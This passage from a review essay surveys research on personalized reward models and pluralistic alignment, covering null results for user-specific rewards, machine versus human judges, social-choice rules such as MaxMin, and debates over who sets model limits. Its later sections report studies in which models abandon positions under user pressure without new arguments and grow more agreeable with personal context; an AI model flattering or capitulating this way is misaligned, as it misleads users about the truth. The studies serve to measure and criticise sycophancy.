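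Besides PRISM, they used Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from about 15,000 people in five countries that records who made each choice. They kept only the English-language data and sampled 200 of the people with at least 50 usable preference pairs. The median person in this sample had 225 pairs, far more than anyone in PRISM.

On Community Alignment, the full model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 64% for the existing reward model. The gain came from the shared part of the model, since removing the user-specific terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Corrected LoRe scored 61% on held-out pairs because it had overfit its training data, where it scored 99.5%.

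The penalty on the user-specific terms might have suppressed a real signal, so Eldagla and colleagues varied it and then removed it. The terms still added nothing. They did not help for the 141 users with at least 200 pairs each, either. The researchers also predicted each person's choices using the reward fitted to a different, randomly chosen person. On both datasets, this worked about as well as using the person's own reward.

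They also tested the situation that reward factorization is meant for. They fitted the shared functions on 140 people, then learned only δ_u for each of 60 newcomers:

| Preference pairs from each newcomer | Shared part only | With user-specific terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

New users' answers never improved the predictions. With five or ten pairs, the user-specific terms seem to have mostly fitted noise. This agrees with the PLUS results on PRISM, where a very different method also failed to beat a population reward for new users.

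A null result could mean that the method can't find individual preferences, so the researchers tested it on artificial ones. They created 60 artificial users with different preferences, who all judged the same pool of answers. In one run, a single shared reward was right 52% of the time, compared with 91% for each user's own reward. The researchers also took PRISM's real answers and added an artificial preference that split the users into two groups with opposite preferences, with 15 pairs per user. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so 15 pairs are enough to find a preference if it is strong and simple.

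Real preferences may differ from the planted ones. In both controls, the planted preferences were directions in the same 4,096 numbers that the method takes as input, so it was guaranteed to be able to represent them. Those numbers come from a single model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers trained to give one score for everybody, and that training may have discarded some of what distinguishes one person's taste from another's. A method with one fixed set of weights per user could also miss tastes that depend on the topic, such as wanting brevity for recipes and detail for medical questions. Restricting Community Alignment to English probably removed some of the cultural differences that the dataset was built to capture.

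Eldagla and colleagues therefore don't claim that people have no individual preferences. Lack of data is a plausible explanation for the PRISM result, but a weaker one for Community Alignment. Without knowing how often these people would make the same choice twice, it is hard to say how much of the unexplained third of their choices is personal taste and how much is noise.

### Human and machine judges

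A personalized system has to predict which of two existing answers a user will prefer, and also write answers the user likes better. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested this with recent models that received information about the user in the prompt, without personalized reward training. The study used real conversations and had people check each stage: extracting facts about the user, deciding which ones matter for a new prompt, and writing the answer.

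The models inferred too much about users. One inferred that a user "is learning French" from a single translation request. The models also marked 40% to 60% of the extracted facts as relevant to a given prompt, while human annotators considered about 20% relevant. An untrained Qwen model, for example, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

In the final stage, five models wrote answers using only facts that most of the annotators had marked as relevant. Three annotators compared each answer with a generic one on a five-point scale, and in 54.6% of cases they rated the personalized answer equal to or worse than the generic one. Average ratings were slightly above neutral for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and below neutral for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4.

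When the same five models acted as judges, all of them rated the personalized answers higher than the people did. Several open-weight models gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned the user's interests, but these mentions had almost no effect on the human ratings. The best model judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37. Reward models trained on the human ratings did no better, with a correlation of around 0.3.

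This casts doubt on many of the win rates reported for personalized RLHF. Machine judges produced P-RLHF's win rates on PRISM, the 72% for PLUS and all of PReF's win rates in simulation. If machine judges score visible personalization higher whether or not it helps, their win rates will overstate how much people benefit.

The human ratings are also limited, because the annotators were judging on behalf of other people and agreed with each other only modestly, with a correlation of 0.33. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person receiving the answer should ideally be the judge. PReF's 28 volunteers judged answers meant for themselves, so that small study is more direct evidence than any of the machine-judged results, even though it can't separate personal fit from general improvement.

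## Should a model serve one shared standard or each user's preferences?

Even a reward model that predicted a user's every choice wouldn't settle whether a model should give people the answers they prefer. Few people object to giving shorter answers to users who prefer them. Following a user's preference is more contentious when a resident asks, "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use this question to compare aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They imagine a population in which 50% want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

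Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, who later built PRISM, addressed this question in *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), a version of which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2024. They expected personalized models to save people effort, give them more say over the technology and serve groups whose preferences get lost in an average. They also expected less privacy, over-reliance on the model, and a more polarized society if everyone hears their own opinions back. They proposed allowing personalization within limits set at three levels. Laws and international agreements would rule out some outputs for everyone, developers would add their own restrictions, and users would decide the rest.

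On the street question, the law might forbid an answer that incites violence against drivers, and a developer might forbid invented statistics. The resident would choose the length and tone. It is less clear whether the resident should also choose the opinion, and most of the later dispute is about cases like this.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguished three things a model could do with a disagreement like this one:

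- **Overton pluralism** presents the range of reasonable answers. The model lays out all three positions on car-free streets and the reasons for each.
- **Steerable pluralism** follows a perspective that someone has specified. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model answers from that standpoint.
- **Distributional pluralism** matches the population's views. Asked many times, the model favours broad expansion in 50% of its answers, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20%.

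A user-specific reward can provide at most steerable pluralism, because it gives higher scores to answers with a range of views only if the user prefers such answers. If a resident only enjoys hearing the case for car-free streets, the answer with the highest reward will make only that case.

Personalization doesn't show any one user the population's distribution of views. If a city's residents were split 50–30–20 among three views and each heard their own view back, the answers across the city would match that split, but no resident would see it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that this makes a system look pluralistic in aggregate while each conversation contains only one view.

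Personalization doesn't even guarantee steerability. A user vector inferred from past choices can slant an answer when the user hasn't asked for it, and the vector may misrepresent that user. When Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on real people's choices, the user-specific terms added nothing. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalization as a neighbouring field, since predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents a population's disagreements.

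A model can match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose a city has equal numbers of drivers and non-drivers, and 80% of non-drivers but 20% of drivers want more car-free streets. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the city's overall 50–50 split.

### One policy, chosen by a fairer rule

If all users share one policy, someone has to choose how to combine their preferences. Standard RLHF combines them by default using something close to a Borda count. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose the rule openly, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Developers would also have to decide whose judgments to collect and in what form.

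In one of their proposals, a model predicts how different people would judge an answer, and a voting rule combines the predictions. User-specific rewards could therefore also help choose a shared policy. The system would predict how each resident would judge the possible answers about the streets, then give everyone the answer that wins the vote.

The choice of rule matters partly because near-duplicate answers can change the rewards that ordinary training produces, as Halpern and colleagues explain. If the training data contain ten paraphrases of "keep current access" and one version of each other position, an answer's Borda count depends mostly on how it does against keeping current access. The number of paraphrases may be an accident of how the answers were sampled.

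*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average with a rule that protects the worst-off group. The method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward r_h for each group h, and trains one policy π to achieve

max over π of [ min over h of average r_h(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ starting model) ]

The inner minimum selects the group the policy currently serves worst, and training improves the policy for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues reported win rates more than 16% higher on average than with standard RLHF, and over 33% higher for minority groups, with no loss for the majority.

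To see how the rule could change the answer about the streets, suppose the three groups of residents give these rewards out of 10:

| Answer | Broad expansion group (50%) | Exemptions group (30%) | Current access group (20%) | Average | Worst-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand broadly | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| Expand with exemptions | 6 | 10 | 6 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Keep current access | 0 | 4 | 10 | 3.2 | 0 |

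Ignoring the KL penalty, maximizing the average reward gives "expand broadly", while MaxMin gives "expand with exemptions". But a small group can change MaxMin's result. If we add a group with 1% of residents who give 10 to keeping current access and 0 to anything else, MaxMin answers "expand broadly" half the time and "keep current access" the other half, and never offers "expand with exemptions". The result can therefore depend heavily on how the developer divides people into groups. MaxMin also assumes that 6 points mean the same for every group, which pairwise choices can't establish.

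With a separate policy for each group, everyone in the table would get a 10. If reward is the right measure, personalization clearly wins.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject that measure in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for what people value, partly because a choice between two answers doesn't record the reasons behind it. A resident who picks the answer in favour of car-free streets may agree with it, or may just find it clearer. They also argue that people often have no settled preference to discover, and that some values can't be put on a common scale.

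Some researchers would instead align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone the system affects. An assistant on a city's planning website might have a duty to explain a street plan's costs, its effects on disabled residents and how to object to it. Drivers, shopkeepers and cyclists could all accept those duties while still disagreeing about the plan. This approach is attractive for public questions, but it leaves a lot unsettled, including who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if they can't agree.

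In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) keeps preferences as the target but wants models to learn each person's separately. She calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some users gain and nobody loses. She would personalize behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length and technical level, but keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. She places value-laden topics in between, where models could personalize only with safeguards such as transparency and user control.

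She answers several objections, with mixed success. One is that personalization destroys the shared standards that people need to hold a system accountable. She calls this a false dichotomy, because a model can adapt its style while its commitment to accuracy and safety stays fixed. This works for tone, but less well for the question about car-free streets, where what residents hear may affect how they vote, and so affect their neighbours. That effect is hard to call private. Personalization also makes auditing harder. An auditor can check a shared model for political slant by asking it the same question repeatedly, but would have to repeat the test for many kinds of user if the model were personalized.

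Gârbacea rejects the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn. She argues that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, should depend on the situation, and she concludes that instability calls for better modelling. That may be right, but a proponent could call for better modelling after any negative result. Modelling how one person's preferences change with the situation would also require more data from that person, and data per person is already the main shortage.

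Gârbacea takes safety more seriously, and discusses manipulation, filter bubbles and the danger that a model that satisfies people's current values gives them no reason to revise those values. She considers these risks manageable, and the harms of refusing to personalize "certain and ongoing". The evidence doesn't support that much confidence on either side. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individuals can make the models worse at judging safety. Nobody has shown that the proposed safeguards would prevent this. But Gârbacea is right that a shared model can also narrow people's views. She cites a study in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

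Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would train models to be competent at solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No user or local majority could override these four requirements. Within them, models should adapt their language and conventions to the user, and on legitimate trade-offs they should present the range of reasonable views. The street question looks like such a trade-off, so a resident should hear all three positions. But the model shouldn't tell a shopkeeper that car-free streets always ruin trade just because the shopkeeper believes it, or help anyone bribe an official for an exemption.

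They also object to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' alternative, because a negotiation among people with harmful values could end up endorsing those values.

Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that the floor is itself a set of cultural values. They accept that they write from within a tradition, but argue that each requirement can be checked against something other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

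This is a good defence of accuracy, but the minimum standard seems too weak for some of the cases they want it to cover. One of their examples of a widespread view that models shouldn't endorse is support for hitting children as discipline, which by their own count is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. A model could describe the harms accurately and still need a moral judgment to refuse to help. Requiring competence doesn't provide that judgment, because they let the user's goal determine which outcome counts.

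### Does personalization make models more agreeable?

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the bigger problem is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. If a resident says all cars should go and the model simply agrees, it hides the disagreement, even if it could have presented many views. They want models to point out conflicts of values and to change position only when the user gives a reason.

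They tested this with two-turn conversations in which the user made a claim and then insisted on a stronger version of it without any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of 100. Human annotators judged only 18% of Claude's revisions and 11% of GPT-4o's to be principled.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A third of the prompts began with a broadly correct claim, where some agreement may be appropriate. The annotators also had to count ambiguous revisions as capitulation, which raises the capitulation rates, although the paper calls them lower bounds. The test also doesn't measure personalization, because the models knew only what the user had said in the conversation.

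In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested personalization by writing 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular synthetic persona. They labelled the claims in the messages as false, contested or impossible to verify. Each of 14 models then answered the same messages on their own and after a profile of the matching persona, a conversation revealing a persona, or a long generic text. An automated grader counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorsed something it should have corrected or qualified. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test answers.

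Putting the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Conversations revealing a persona also raised it, even when they came from a different persona, while the generic text lowered it slightly. Any personal context seems to make models somewhat more agreeable, even when it doesn't show what the user believes.

This is the best evidence here that personalization increases sycophancy, but the test messages were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the increase in everyday use could be quite different. The models also received the profile as text, and none had been trained on user-specific rewards. I expect a policy trained on a user's own approval to be at least as vulnerable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

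Other studies found smaller differences between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored memory profiles to more agreement in some models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model builds poor profiles. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalized advice was significantly more emotionally validating in six of nine models. But the models also became less likely to accept the way users framed their problems, and personalization didn't systematically change whom they blamed in moral disputes, so a model can apparently be warmer to someone without agreeing with them more.

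Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether human annotators reward agreement, as both Vishwarupe's group and Kazeev and Phan assume. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, but by only 1.5 in Community Alignment. On invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback favours flattery therefore depends a lot on who is judging and what the researchers ask them to do.

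### OpenAI's limits, and who should set them

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is a current example of adapting to users within limits. OpenAI reorganized the spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the order of authority: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

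OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, so that style depends more on what users like, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the firmest prohibitions hadn't changed. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use don't yet fully follow it.

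The Spec also warns against optimizing for immediate approval, which is roughly what a preference pair records. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes tells the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, but not to treat its guess about their eventual decision as one they have made. If a resident's past conversations show a dislike of cars, the model could mention that some people with limited mobility depend on them, but it shouldn't presume that the resident would eventually support exemptions.

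Kirk's group, Gârbacea, Kazeev and Phan, and OpenAI all want some limits that users can't change, and all would let style vary. The disagreement is over contested moral and political questions. Gârbacea would let the answer about car-free streets lean toward the resident's values, with safeguards. Kazeev and Phan would have the model set out the reasonable positions, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would have it raise the opposing case even if the resident objected.

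They also disagree about who should set the limits. Kirk and colleagues left the outermost limits to law and society, whereas a company writes them in the Model Spec. Gârbacea wants public deliberation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want negotiation among everyone affected. Kazeev and Phan would publish the minimum standard and let outsiders challenge it, but base it on external benchmarks rather than a vote.

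Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, suggest that competition between AI providers could help align AI with each user's preferences. In their game-theoretic model, providers with their own agendas compete for users, who pick whichever provider helps them decide best. For example, a carmaker's chatbot that must give everyone the same answers may withhold useful facts about car-free streets because some residents would use them to campaign against cars. If it can answer each resident separately, it must serve each one well or lose them to a rival. Collina and colleagues prove that if the providers' interests, taken together, roughly cover each user's, personalization lets every user do nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider working from the information all providers share.

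The proof assumes that residents can tell which chatbot helps them make better decisions. If they instead chose the one that agreed with them most, competition would reward flattery.
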